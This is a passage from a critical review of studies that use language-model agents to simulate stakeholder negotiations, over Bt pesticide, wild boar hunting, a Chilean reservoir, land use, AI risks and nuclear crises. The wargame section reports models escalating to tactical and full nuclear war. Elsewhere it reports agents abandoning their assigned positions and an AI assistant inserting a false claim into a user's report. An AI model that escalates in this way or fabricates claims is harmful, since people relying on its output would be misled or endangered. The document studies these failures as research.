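Fetsch and colleagues took two disputes through the first four steps of the workflow that Ehling-Schulz and colleagues had proposed, from choosing the parties to agreeing on a deal. The first dispute, between a food safety authority, consumers and farmers, was over whether farmers in Central Europe should keep using Bt as a biopesticide. The second, between hunters, farmers and animal protection campaigners, was over whether Germany should ban wild boar hunting. Boar numbers in Europe have grown for about 30 years, and the animals ruin crops and spread African swine fever. The campaigners object to the suffering hunting causes and prefer contraception, fences or feed that keeps boar away from the crops.

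Members of the project team chose these groups and played the roles themselves. Between May and August 2024, they met online twice for each dispute, for two hours each time, with a colleague as chair. The trial is small, but its supplement records which deals the players refused and why, so readers can compare the agents' proposals with the players' responses.

### From position papers to scores

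Each player first wrote a short position paper under headings such as short-term goals, scientific foundation and ethical foundation. In the Bt case, the team gave these papers to GPT-4o in a single prompt and asked it for a list of issues and options. The players then discussed the list and added points the model had left out.

In the boar case, three GPT-4 agents, one for each party, discussed hunting with each other and could consult Wikipedia, a search engine and a preprint archive. GPT-4 extracted the issues from their conversation, and the players revised them. GPT-4o then suggested options, which the players also revised. Fetsch and colleagues argue that a simulated discussion produces richer issues than separate position papers, because it includes arguments and signs of flexibility as well as demands. That is plausible, but they used each method on a different dispute, so the trial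 can't show which works better.

The Bt dispute had six issues with three options each, which makes 729 possible deals. The boar dispute had five issues, four with three options and one with four, which makes 324. The lists have flaws that a designer could easily repeat. In the Bt case, consumer safety, environmental impact and regulation all involve monitoring, so a player who mainly wanted good monitoring had to spread points over three issues. In the boar case, one option would compensate farmers with money from hunting licences and hunting tourism, while an option under another issue would ban hunting tourism. A deal containing both makes little sense, but a party that likes both options would get full points for them.

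Each player distributed 100 points as in the flood barrier example, except that the least favourite option on an issue could still receive points. The players set their own thresholds and kept their scores secret from each other. The team put the scores into the agents' briefs and ran the cooperative version of the game from *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*. A negotiation lasted 12 turns, and on each turn an agent either endorsed an earlier deal or proposed a new one. No party in the boar case had a veto like the food safety authority's.

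In every run, one of the three parties acted as the "moderator" and made the opening and final proposals. The team repeated the simulation with each party in this role. The term is confusing because the moderator in the human meetings was neutral.

### The consumer's refusal

The agents' leading deal in the Bt case, with 39.7%, combined strict safety testing for consumers (A1), moderate environmental monitoring (B2), standard regulation with periodic reviews (C2), regular checks for resistant pests (D2), generous support for farmers (E1) and regular updates to the public (F2).

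It is hard to tell whether the 39.7% is a share of runs or of turns. The caption to the distribution refers to deals proposed in "all simulation rounds", and elsewhere in the article a round is one agent's turn. But Fetsch and colleagues also describe each proposed deal as the result of 12 rounds, which suggests one deal per run. If the figure counts turns, a deal that appears early and keeps attracting endorsements could count ten times in a single run, and the percentage wouldn't measure how often negotiations ended that way. The article doesn't state the number of runs. No fraction with a denominator below 58 rounds to 39.7%, so the team must have counted at least 58 deals. That would be a respectable number if each deal came from a separate run, but a handful of runs could produce 58 turns.

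The players of the farmer and the authority accepted the leading deal. The consumer refused it because of issue F, communication, and would accept only F1, which adds comprehensive information about safety measures and labels on sprayed products. The three then agreed to reveal their scores for this issue:

| | F1 comprehensive, with labels | F2 regular updates | F3 minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 0 | 1 | 3 |
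| Food safety authority | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Consumer | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum** | **21** | **10** | **4** |

They settled on F1 and left the other five options unchanged. The change lowered the farmer's score by 1 point and the authority's by 8, and raised the consumer's by 20. Because each party's total is the sum of its scores on the issues, the joint total rose by 11 points, whatever the parties scored on the other five issues. The deal that the agents proposed most often therefore can't have had the highest joint score.

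This calculation assumes that a point is worth the same to everybody, which the method doesn't guarantee. A farmer whose income depends on Bt and a consumer who is mildly worried about tomatoes each get 100 points to distribute. Still, only a fairly large difference in what a point is worth would reverse the result. F2 would come out ahead only if each of the authority's points counted for more than about 2.4 of the consumer's (19 divided by 8), or each of the farmer's for more than 12.

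It is unclear why the agents preferred F2. The authority liked it best and had the veto, which may have been enough. The wording of the options may also have contributed. GPT-4o had helped to write the options, which on most issues ran from strict to minimal, with a middle one called "moderate", "balanced" or "regular". The leading deal takes the middle option on four of the six issues. An agent told to find a compromise without seeing the others' scores might reasonably guess that the middle option is acceptable to everyone, though on issue F it was worth nothing to the consumer. An organiser could test whether the wording mattered by removing the adjectives from the options and running the game again.

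The refusal also shows that the simulation and the human players followed different rules. Only the authority had a veto in the simulation, but among the human players the consumer's refusal was enough to reopen the deal. If the players intended to require everyone's consent, the agents should have negotiated under the same rule. Even then, the consumer's agent might have accepted a deal without labels unless its threshold was above 80, because labels were worth only 20 of its 100 points, whereas the person playing the consumer refused any deal without them.

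The final deal also leaves the central factual dispute unresolved. A1 requires rigorous testing until someone proves that Bt is harmless to people, and experts disagree about what the existing evidence shows. The parties would probably have to negotiate again to decide what counts as proof.

### A package on wild boar

In the boar case, the deals A2 B2 C2 D2 E1 and A2 B4 C2 D3 E2 tied for first place with only 16.7% each. Both allow moderate hunting within guidelines (A2) and give farmers moderate compensation and help with measures such as fencing (C2). They differ mainly on coexistence with the animals. B2 combines ethical hunting with non-lethal methods, while B4 gives priority to non-lethal methods and bans hunting tourism.

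The farmer and hunter players accepted both. The animal protection player, who had put 80 of 100 points on issues A and B together, objected to the outcome on those two. This time the players revealed their priorities but not all their scores. The hunter could accept nothing weaker than A2. The animal protection player could accept A2 if it came with B4, and the farmer had no objection to B4. They agreed on A2, B4, C2 and D2 (promoting hunting culture and ethical wildlife management equally). They did not decide whether monitoring should be comprehensive or moderate (issue E), which affects the cost, so strictly speaking the negotiation was unfinished.

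One of the agents' two leading deals already combined A2 and B4, the central compromise that the players adopted once they knew each other's priorities. This is the trial's best evidence that such a simulation can find useful options. It is also a reason to show people several deals instead of only the most frequent one, because a small change in the counts could have moved the useful deal out of first place.

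### Is the leading deal an equilibrium?

Fetsch and colleagues describe the negotiation as a search for a Nash equilibrium, a point where the parties' preferences balance. The definition in game theory is stricter and requires that nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy. Counting proposals can't establish that. The team would have had to change one agent's strategy, keep the others fixed and see whether that agent's score rose, and they report no such test. The agents weren't trying to maximise their own scores either. In the cooperative game, *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* models each agent as giving its own score no more weight than anybody else's.

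An equilibrium would not single out one deal either. If two parties will sign only a certain deal, and that deal is above the third party's threshold, the third party does best to sign it too. The same reasoning works for every feasible deal, so all of them can be equilibria. Even the much simpler problem of dividing a pie by successive offers has no unique equilibrium outcome once there are more than two players, as *On Equilibria of N-seller and N-buyer Bargaining Games* (2015) notes.

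A related idea, the *Nash bargaining solution*, does select a deal. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) defines it for any number of players as the outcome with the largest product of gains. With three parties and the thresholds as the value of walking away, the product is

(*S*₁ − *τ*₁) × (*S*₂ − *τ*₂) × (*S*₃ − *τ*₃)

In the flood barrier example, with thresholds of 40 for the town, 55 for the farmers and 45 for the conservationists, two deals were feasible. A medium barrier with medium compensation gives gains of 25, 5 and 15 points over those thresholds, and their product is 1,875. With large compensation, the gains are 0, 30 and 0, so the product is zero and the solution is medium compensation. Doubling all of one party's points, including its threshold, would double every product and leave the ranking unchanged, which avoids part of the problem of comparing points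 between parties.

Whether F1 or F2 gives the higher product depends on the parties' thresholds. If the agents' leading deal gave every party 20 points more than its threshold, the product would be 8,000 with F2 and 19 × 12 × 40 = 9,120 with F1. If it gave each party only 10 points more, the product would be 1,000 with F2 and 540 with F1. Once an organiser has the scores and thresholds, a short program can rank all 729 deals by their product without a language model. It would be sensible to show the players that ranking next to the agents' proposals.

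### The moderator's advantage

The agents' preferred options varied with which party moderated. Fetsch and colleagues attribute this to the moderator being able to start and end with an option it likes. They consider this useful because making an outnumbered party the moderator can stop the other two from settling everything between themselves.

But the effect also makes the combined percentages hard to interpret. Suppose a deal appears in 80% of runs when the farmer moderates and in 20% when either of the others does. With equal rotation, the combined figure would be 40%, which doesn't match the rate under any of the moderators. Rotation doesn't make the result neutral either. If two parties are allied against the third, they make two-thirds of the opening and closing proposals. An organiser should report the results for each moderator separately, as the supplement does in its charts. A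 lead under all three moderators is stronger evidence for an option than a large combined percentage.

The trial can't separate the advantage of opening from that of closing, because the same party always did both. Opening probably matters on its own, as it did in Xu and colleagues' debates. The effect may be larger when all the agents are copies of one model. In *NomicLaw* (2025), a law-making game for language models, the first proposer's rule eventually won in about 25% of runs when the agents shared a model and in 12% when they did not. Running all nine combinations of opener and closer possible with three parties would show which role matters more. Xu and colleagues also shifted influence towards an agent by making it less agreeable. This change could help a party in a bad speaking position, but the organiser would be altering the party's character to correct a fault in the procedure.

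Fetsch and colleagues sensibly recommend an experienced, impartial moderator for real negotiations, but none of their simulated negotiations had one. Their results may therefore be a better guide to talks in which an interested party writes both the first and last drafts than to moderated talks.

### Saving time and keeping people in charge

The researchers argue that simulation is useful because stakeholders have too little time and too much information. Both disputes reached an agreement within the planned four hours of meetings, and the simulation could have helped by giving participants a complete draft to criticise. Without one, three people facing 729 possible deals could spend most of a meeting deciding where to begin. The consumer could accept the draft on five of the six issues and name the one that remained.

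It is unclear whether this saved time, because no group negotiated the same disputes without the agents. The four hours also leave out the time spent setting up the software. A fair test would give several groups the same position papers and scoring sheets. Some groups would also receive the agents' deals, some a ranking from a simple program, and some neither. The comparison with the simple program matters most, because adding up the scores would have put F1 ahead of F2 before anyone met.

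Such a test could also show whether the draft discouraged people from looking for other options. In the Bt case, the players kept five of the agents' six options, perhaps because they were good or because they were already in the draft. *Balancing food safety and sustainability* (Wiedmann, Sunil and colleagues, 2026) cites work suggesting that policymakers often choose the first option that seems sufficient, not the best one. Two of its authors also worked on the trial.

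The case for keeping people in charge is stronger. Fetsch and colleagues consider human supervision essential because language models invent facts, miscalculate and reproduce biases, and they credit the discussion with protecting minority opinions. Their results support this, since in both disputes two players accepted a leading deal that the third could not, and the discussion produced terms that all three could accept. The software can also run without people, to explore possible negotiations beforehand, but anyone who had relied on that alone in the Bt case would have gone into the talks expecting the consumer to give up labels. In *AI-powered risk negotiation mechanism to support the interaction among sectors*, a presentation to a World Organisation for Animal Health platform, Sepe (2025) also leaves the decisions to experts in the field.

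### Colleagues in costume

The testers belonged to the team that had designed the procedure. They presumably wanted it to work, and they had no members or voters to answer to. A real consumer representative who made concessions on safety testing would have to explain them to an organisation. The agreements therefore show that cooperative colleagues can complete the procedure, but they are weak evidence that farmers and consumer groups would accept the same terms.

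Real participants might also have formed different alliances. In the trial, the farmer and the hunter accepted the same deals. In the focus groups of *Perceptions and practices of Swedish wild boar hunters*, hunters acknowledged that some farmers were eager to reduce the number of boar, but hunters generally saw them as a valuable resource to keep and develop. They also worried about what swine fever would do to local farms, so an alliance with farmers is possible but would be less straightforward. The trial's options for controlling the population range from strict to minimal, and none includes keeping plenty of boar to hunt. German hunters may have different views from Swedish ones, but a few conversations with them would have shown whether an option was missing.

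Absent parties may also object to the cost. The Bt agreement promises farmers significant support and subsidies, but none of the three players represented the people who would pay for them, which can make such promises easy to agree to.

Recruiting outsiders for a day is feasible. In May 2023, the French project *ZOOJEU* brought 23 people together to play a game about managing Q fever, an infection that people catch from livestock. They were four goat farmers, 12 animal health professionals, six human health professionals and a patient. One of the farmers had also had Q fever and could speak as both farmer and patient, a combination that three separate briefs would probably miss. The organisers collected feedback forms from the participants and judged the event a success, though this was again their own evaluation.

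ECVPH's *AI-assisted Risk Negotiation to Tackle One Health Challenges* has since announced a two-day training workshop for September 2026, led by Fetsch, in which up to 15 participants would use the negotiation tool on one shared problem and analyse how different set-ups change the outcome. For a problem like Bt, they could first test how giving the consumer a veto changes the result.

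## Trials in water, land use, regulation and diplomacy

The players in the Bt and boar trial were colleagues who wrote their own position papers. Other researchers have built agents from interviews with people in the dispute, from experts' ratings of political leaders, or from little more than a job title. They also vary widely in what they compare the results with, and sometimes they make no comparison with anything outside the simulation.

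### A reservoir that every agent came to oppose

*Who Speaks for the Water?* (Lillo-Saavedra, Salgado-Vargas and colleagues, 2026) simulated two years of argument over a proposed reservoir in Chile's Longaví River basin. Most of the rain there falls between May and August, but crops need most of their water between September and March, so farmers have good reason to want storage. But water runs short towards the ends of the canals, and a new reservoir raises the question of who would get the extra water.

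The simulated population had 75 smallholders, 25 larger producers with modern irrigation, three elected canal presidents, a forestry company and the state agency in charge of the project. Two of the four scenarios added an environmental NGO and the water users' organisation that allocates water rights along the river. The team based the agents' profiles on nine interviews and a survey of 293 water users, and collected arguments for the agents to use from 456 press articles and official documents. Every agent ran on Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop.

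Each simulated month, the software picks pairs of agents. One agent writes an argument for the other, which accepts it, rejects it or answers with a counter-argument. A separate evaluator reads the reply and decides whether the receiver has moved towards support (+1), towards opposition (−1) or not at all (0). The receiver's opinion then changes by this rule:

new opinion = old opinion + susceptibility × direction of change

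Opinions range from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour), and susceptibility ranges from 0 to 1 depending on the type of agent. At the end of the month, the software summarises all the messages and includes the summary in every agent's next prompt.

About 41% of the agents supported the reservoir at the start, and support fell to zero in all four scenarios. This took seven or eight months when the NGO and the water users' organisation took part. Without them, it took ten months in one scenario and 14 in the other, where support first rose to 52%.

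### Distrust or an artefact?

Lillo-Saavedra and colleagues call this *discursive closure*. Complaints about unfair distribution and unreliable institutions accumulate until there is hardly any room left to argue for the reservoir. The survey gives this explanation some support. 84% of respondents described the state agency as absent from their area, 57% said the water users' organisation was "not at all present", and 60% of the reported water conflicts remained unresolved. The researchers argue that the organisation sped up the collapse without persuading anybody, because its presence activated existing distrust.

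They also give a rival explanation as the study's first limitation. Qwen3-8B may simply favour arguments against large infrastructure projects, because its training text probably contains a lot of criticism of them. They tried no other model and did not calibrate the agents against observed opinions about the reservoir.

The unanimity of the opposition is strong evidence against reading the result as a picture of the valley. The opponents included the forestry company, whose profile describes it as favourable to the reservoir, and the state agency that runs the project. Distrust of the state could explain why smallholders would oppose a reservoir, but it is a poor explanation for the agency opposing its own project. At least some of the agents had stopped representing their assigned parties.

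Chance is also an unlikely explanation. If agents simply copied a random partner's opinion, an evenly split group of 105 would typically need more than 7,000 exchanges to become unanimous. These simulations had between 378 and 854. Something pushed opinion steadily in one direction, but the experiment can't show whether the profiles or the model caused this. Either way, the monthly summary may have strengthened the push, because once most messages opposed the reservoir, every agent would have read a summary dominated by opposition, whatever its neighbours thought.

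Collapse came faster when the NGO and the water users' organisation took part. This is the best evidence for the distrust explanation, but it is weak. The two always joined together, so their effects can't be separated. The article also reports only one run of each scenario, so a difference of a few months could easily be chance. The variety of arguments rose slightly in every scenario. This doesn't refute closure, since people can find many reasons for the same conclusion, but it leaves the unanimity as the main sign that any closure happened.

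Some of the other findings follow from the design. The abstract reports that exchanges between smallholders accounted for 77–79% of all opinion changes, but this was in the two scenarios without the NGO and the water users' organisation, where smallholders made up 75 of 105 agents and the network favoured contact within large and closely related groups. The researchers interpret the state agency's failure to persuade anyone in three scenarios as a sign that it lacks legitimacy, but they had defined it as an agent "without persuasive capacity" that collects other agents' arguments. It had a 10% success rate in the fourth scenario, so the description and the software may not match. The NGO's 67% success rate in one scenario is based on three exchanges, two of which succeeded.

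The researchers compare the simulated debate with their fieldwork, and the priorities match. Fair distribution and water security each account for more than a fifth of the arguments, and the environment for less than a twentieth. But the same fieldwork supplied the profiles, arguments and categories, so the match mainly shows that the model's output stayed close to the material it was given. None of the survey figures in the article measures support for the reservoir, and the researchers chose the starting opinions so that no side would dominate.

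A few more runs would help decide between the explanations. The team could give the same profiles to a different model, or keep the model and remove the distrust from the profiles. They could also propose a reservoir that the smallholders would own and manage themselves. If every agent still opposed it, distrust of the state would no longer be a convincing explanation. Asking the 293 water users what they think of the reservoir would be even better.

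Lillo-Saavedra and colleagues see such models more as a way to explore how a consultation might go than to predict it. An organiser could reasonably use the transcripts to prepare answers to the complaints about distribution, but it would be a serious mistake to conclude from them, and report to a ministry, that the valley will reject the reservoir within 14 months.

### Giving evidence to simulated officials

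*Simulating multiple human perspectives in socio-ecological systems using large language models* presents a land-use prototype built around a stylised case that isn't meant to represent a particular place. An environmental NGO lobbies for conservation, and an association of land users lobbies for meat production. An agricultural and an environmental institution each argue for their own policies, and a legal consultant advises. A senior institution hears from them all, sets targets for meat production and protected land, and divides the budget. The researchers wrote these roles, and the main text doesn't name the language model they used. A conventional land-use model, in which rule-based farmers and other users compete for land, calculates the effects of each policy.

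The user first watched a run without taking part. The senior agent split the budget almost evenly and set such modest targets that both institutions accumulated large surpluses. The user thought the agents argued plausibly for their own interests but never had to give anything up. The research agent was little help because its recommendations were vague and it compared the targets with averages over time when it should have used the actual outcomes.

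The user then took over the research role and recommended giving agriculture 60%, 70% and 70% of the budget in the last three phases. The senior agent gave it 55%, 60% and 45%, though another passage in the article puts the last figure at 55%. Before the final decision, the NGO demanded at least half the budget for conservation, and the senior agent also cited laws that require a balance between farming and the environment. The user felt frustrated and disappointed, and wanted to try again, stressing the bad consequences of ignoring the advice more.

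The article compares this to real policymaking, where governments often move in small steps and scientific advice loses out to competing interests. The comparison is fair, but the senior agent was following the researchers' instruction to balance the parties' interests, so its compromises don't show that a real ministry would have chosen similar figures. The only outside evidence is one user's reflection.

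The exercise does seem to have worked as a rehearsal, though. The user experienced a real difficulty of the job, staying politically neutral while trying to have influence, and came away with a strategy to test. The researchers suspected that a person's short note might carry little weight beside the agents' long statements, so they provided an AI assistant to draft reports. The assistant inserted a false claim about "significant fluctuations" in meat supply, and the user left it in. Limiting the length of the agents' messages would be a simpler solution for an organiser who copies the design.

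### Lists of risks from imagined stakeholders

Some simulations use language models only to predict what each party would worry about, without any bargaining. This corresponds to the early steps of risk negotiation, and the quality of the answers is easier to check.

*Who Sees the Risk?* (Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to the risks of AI systems. The researchers had GPT-4o name nine stakeholders each for a medical diagnosis assistant, a self-driving vehicle and a fraud detector. Those for the medical assistant included surgeons, nurses, patients and family members. Each stakeholder's brief was a single phrase, such as "surgeons using" the assistant, or the assistant "that impacts" patients. IBM's Risk Atlas Nexus then used a language model to pick the risks relevant to each stakeholder from a catalogue.

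Because small changes in wording can alter a model's answer, the team rephrased each description in six ways. They kept a risk on a stakeholder's final list only if it appeared for every version that produced any risks. They recorded a conflict when a risk was on at least one stakeholder's list but not on another's. They found conflicts over 20 of 30 risks for fraud detection, 14 of 25 for the vehicle and 10 of 47 for the medical assistant.

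Some of the agreement about the medical assistant may come from risks that the tool named inconsistently and the strict rule removed. A risk that no stakeholder kept also counts as agreement, and most of the judgements in the study were "not a risk". The result therefore does not show that hospitals are more harmonious than banks. Yadav and colleagues did not compare the lists with the views of real surgeons or patients, and they acknowledge that generated stakeholders may miss the complexity of real ones. The method could still suggest interview questions, particularly when two roles give opposite reasons for their judgements.

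Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, went further and tested whether such a list helps people, using a companion chatbot as the example. The software starts with five general roles, such as developer and regulator, and prompts each one to name others the chatbot affects. It repeats this with the new roles until no more appear or it reaches a limit. The agents then exchange ideas with their neighbours in a network. The software ranks the resulting risks partly by who raised them. One ranking gives more weight to risks raised by stakeholders who connect otherwise separate groups, such as a parent or a clinical pharmacist.

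Five experts rated the risks on several scales, including a five-point scale for novelty. On novelty, this ranking scored 3.48, compared with 2.32 for a single model and 2.98 for agents without the network. Most of the improvement came from finding more stakeholders, since the same network and ranking scored only 2.36 with the original five roles. An organiser with limited time would probably do better to work on the list of parties first, and then on who talks to whom.

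The experts' ratings need some caution. The experts found the product manager's agent unoriginal when it raised incompatibility with existing infrastructure. They gave top marks to the parent's concern that users would rely on the chatbot at the expense of real relationships, although Zhou and colleagues note that earlier literature describes this harm. The simulated systems also missed more than half of the risks that 45 AI practitioners had listed in workshops, matching only 108 of 244.

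In a second test, 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, worked in 11 teams to trace the consequences of the chatbot. Five teams started from the practitioners' risks and six from the simulated ones. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate consequences per team, but the teams with the simulated list found more indirect ones, so they averaged 21.1 consequences in total, against 15.6 for the other teams. This is the most useful outside check in this section because it measured how the simulated risks affected people doing the intended task.

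The wording may explain part of the difference. The practitioners' list contains entries such as "Possibilities of scams", whereas the simulated list has full sentences about a chatbot missing signs that a user is in danger. Asking what happens next is easier when an entry already describes an event. A fairer comparison would have an editor rewrite both lists in the same style. The test also counted ideas without checking whether the extra ones were good. Zhou and colleagues recommend the tool for preparing a workshop and warn against giving its output to auditors or regulators as a substitute for evidence from stakeholders.

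### Help for negotiators and models of parliaments

*Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation*, an early attempt to help working negotiators, had GPT-4 fill in planning templates for two real but anonymised cases. The templates are for separating agreed facts from disputed ones and identifying the motives behind a party's position. For one case, the researchers compared GPT-4's templates with ones that practitioners had completed, and the average similarity was 0.92 or 0.93 on a scale where 1 is identical. The measure compares the general meaning of texts, so two accounts of the same case can score highly even if they disagree about who would accept what. The study also gives no score for a bad template, so it is hard to say how good 0.93 is.

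The interviews with 13 negotiators are more informative. The negotiators liked the idea of getting through long documents quickly and finding arguments they had overlooked, and some already used ChatGPT. They also worried about leaking confidential information and about getting a Western view of conflicts elsewhere. One said the key part of the job was touring the region and meeting different groups. A model given the case file can help a negotiator prepare for such a trip, but the file contains only what people have already found out.

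*Large Language Model Multi Agent Systems*, by Arnold, Cross and colleagues, proposes a simulation that has a much better chance of being properly tested. Political scientists often wait decades for the minutes of closed meetings, so the team wants agents to reconstruct how a negotiation might have gone. They chose committees of the European Parliament, where live streams and position briefings provide plenty of material. The agents receive the initial document, then negotiate and vote over several rounds until they produce a final one. The abstract describes the design and reports no results.

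Committees are attractive because they negotiate repeatedly under similar rules, and each time leave a final text to compare with the simulated one. A reservoir or a pesticide approval provides only one outcome, years later. The researchers would have to use negotiations that ended after the model was trained, so that the results aren't in its training data. They should also compare the agents with a simple guess, such as the unchanged initial draft, because if the committee keeps most of the draft, even a useless simulation will look accurate.

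### Where escalation comes from

Most of the agents so far have been rather accommodating, at least towards each other, but in simulated military crises the reported problem is often escalation. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Schneider, 2024) reported that all five models tested showed some form of escalation, including arms races and, in rare cases, nuclear strikes.

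In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied this in more detail with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played the leader of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with one other state. The states were fictional, with profiles loosely inspired by the Cold War, and the seven scenarios included a struggle over resources and a threat to a regime's survival. Each turn, the model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved simultaneously. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war and were described to the models in words, without numbers.

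*Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) reports on 21 games with 329 turns in total. The models used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning those for the battlefield, in 64% to 86% of the games they played. Opponents de-escalated in response only 25% of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

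GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it was restrained, used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every match against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of its matches. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Still, an organiser who adds a time limit to a stakeholder negotiation should also run it without one, since the limit could affect one model much more than another.

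Payne compares the models' behaviour with theories of deterrence and escalation. The study had no human players, so it can't show that people in the same game would have made concessions. The rules may also have discouraged concessions, because every game produced a winner, usually by knockout, and a side that conceded moved closer to losing. Some of the worst outcomes occurred because the software occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one to simulate accidents. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because of this rule, although the actions it had chosen were already extreme. Gemini chose full nuclear war once.

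League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected similar behaviour but didn't find it at first. They simulated a long-standing border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. The agents set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. In the first version, they avoided war but carried out some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the agents still avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, they gave Red an explicit objective to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

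One explanation for escalation is that the training text contains much more about coercion and deterrence than about how crises ended peacefully. League and Dawson suggest that the objective of the game matters more. They admit that a few runs of each version can't settle this, and that their game differed from Payne's in both the goals and the menu of options. The missing experiment is Payne's menu without an assigned objective. If the agents didn't escalate there either, the objective would be the more likely cause. If they did, the menu might also be a cause, since a long list of military options may suggest that a leader ought to use them.

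A stakeholder's brief has to say what the party wants, so the organiser can't avoid the issue by leaving out the objective and can only choose how to word it. The brief in the sports-zone game describes a party that prefers any deal above its threshold to none, whereas Red's objective was to prevail. Between these extremes, "obtain compensation that covers your losses" leaves more room for agreement than "win the dispute over compensation". It would be worth running both versions before attributing an agreement or a breakdown to the farmers.

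### Simulated leaders and human players

In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), people played through an Arctic crisis against an AI that made Russia's decisions. The AI put sustained pressure on the human players. But even when guided by a simple model of Russian priorities, it behaved in a highly rationalised way that could understate the role of leaders' psychology and political volatility. A government's behaviour in a crisis may depend heavily on who leads it, so someone who rehearsed only against this AI might be unprepared for an angry or erratic opponent.

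*ARENA*, a tool from the Hague think tank HCSS, tries to supply the missing psychology. Political psychologists rate each leader, and the brief is a five-layer profile based on their ratings. HCSS used the tool to simulate the collapse of a ceasefire in Ukraine, with seven leaders representing Russia, Ukraine, the United States, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and NATO. It combined four possible causes of the collapse with four outside shocks, such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, to make 16 scenarios, and ran each one ten times.

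Every cause and every shock appears in 40 runs, enough to notice a large difference between causes or between shocks. Each scenario has only ten runs, too few to rule out a less common ending. Extra runs also can't correct errors in how the model interprets a leader's profile. An expert may correctly describe a leader as impulsive, but the model may still poorly predict what an impulsive leader would do.

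HCSS states that ARENA is "not a forecasting tool" and offers the findings as hypotheses. The resulting report still makes seven recommendations to NATO and European policymakers, according to Willemsen's summary in *Know Thy Enemy, Know Thyself* (2026). Advice to prepare for several kinds of escalation can be sensible without a forecast, but advice to prepare for one danger before another depends on how likely each is, which the simulation hasn't established.

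In *Russia–Ukraine Peace & Stability* (Taylor, 2026), people do the negotiating. Taylor, a retired defence analyst, used GPT to help develop the game and draft its materials, which took a few hours. Six players or teams, each with a one-page brief, represent Russia, Ukraine, the United States, China, Türkiye and a coalition of European governments and institutions. They negotiate over 12 issues, including territory, sanctions and frozen assets, in eight turns that each represent about a month. The game is a prototype, but this division of labour makes sense for organisers who can gather the participants, because the language model saves preparation time while people still decide what their side would accept.

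Under one of its rules, players can argue about the consequences of an agreement, but nobody can use an argument to decide what another government voluntarily accepts. China may offer Ukraine an incentive, but only the Ukrainian player can accept it. If the parties agree on a monitoring mission, the players separately estimate how likely it is to work and roll dice for the result. This rule would improve many simulations with stakeholder agents. In a Bt negotiation, it would prevent the authority's agent from announcing that the farmers had consented, and would distinguish a promise to monitor residues from successful monitoring. That distinction is easily lost when one language model writes both a party's move and its effects, which is partly why Matlin (2026), in *Position*, wants an auditable safety case before such wargames inform policy.

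### Grounding and outside checks

The trials rarely combine good briefs for the agents with good checks on the results. The Longaví model has the most detailed local material, but its researchers compared the results only with the fieldwork used to build it. The brainstorming agents were given little more than the names of their roles, but they faced the most practical test.

| Trial | Basis of the briefs | What the researchers compared the results with |
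|---|---|---|
| Reservoir, Lillo-Saavedra and colleagues | 9 interviews, survey of 293 water users, 456 documents | The same fieldwork |
| Land use, *Simulating multiple human perspectives* | Roles written by the researchers | One user's reflections and general accounts of policymaking |
| AI risk judgements, Yadav and colleagues | One phrase for each generated stakeholder | Nothing outside the simulation |
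| AI risk brainstorming, Zhou and colleagues | Generated role names and a description of the chatbot | 244 risks from 45 practitioners, and an exercise with 11 teams |
| Humanitarian templates, *Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation* | Two real, anonymised cases | Practitioners' templates for one case, and 13 interviews |
| Parliamentary committees, Arnold and colleagues | Live streams and position briefings (planned) | Records of real committees (planned) |
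| Nuclear crisis, Payne | Fictional states loosely inspired by the Cold War | Theories of deterrence and escalation |
| Border dispute, League and Dawson | Fictional states | Earlier simulations |
| Ceasefire collapse, HCSS | Experts' psychological ratings of seven leaders | Nothing yet; HCSS invites others to challenge and replicate the findings |
| Peace negotiation, Taylor | One-page briefs drafted with GPT, for human players | Nothing yet; the game is a prototype |

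## How the agents' bargaining compares with people's

None of these trials put people and agents through the same negotiation, so they can't show whether the agents bargained as people would. A few researchers have made that comparison, mostly in games much simpler than a dispute over a reservoir.

### What a fair comparison needs

For a fair comparison, people and agents have to play the same game, with the same options, scores and speaking order, and each agent should get exactly the information a person in its seat would get. Incentives are harder to match. Experimenters can pay people for every point they win, but they can only instruct a model, so the instructions have to give it the same goal that people are paid to pursue. Otherwise, a difference between people's and agents' concessions may only reflect the instructions.

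Wang and colleagues warn that a model may recognise that it is in an experiment and adapt its answers, or repeat material from its training data. A newly invented game with randomly drawn scores prevents most of this repetition.

Researchers also need to measure more than the final deal. Suppose two negotiations over the flood barrier end in the same deal, with medium compensation for the farmers. In one, the farmers demand large compensation until the last round, while in the other they offer to settle for medium compensation in their first message. A town official would get very different practice from the two groups. A useful comparison records who conceded, when, how much, and what they got in return.

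### Three people trading chips

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to meeting these conditions with more than two parties. The researchers recruited 216 people online in the United States and put them in groups of three. Each player began with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everybody, while each player had a private value for every other colour, drawn at random between 10 cents and $1. On each turn, one player offered chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two simultaneously accepted or refused. If both accepted, the software picked one of them at random. A game ended after nine proposals. Each person played two games and was paid a fixed fee plus the increase in the value of their chips in one of the games.

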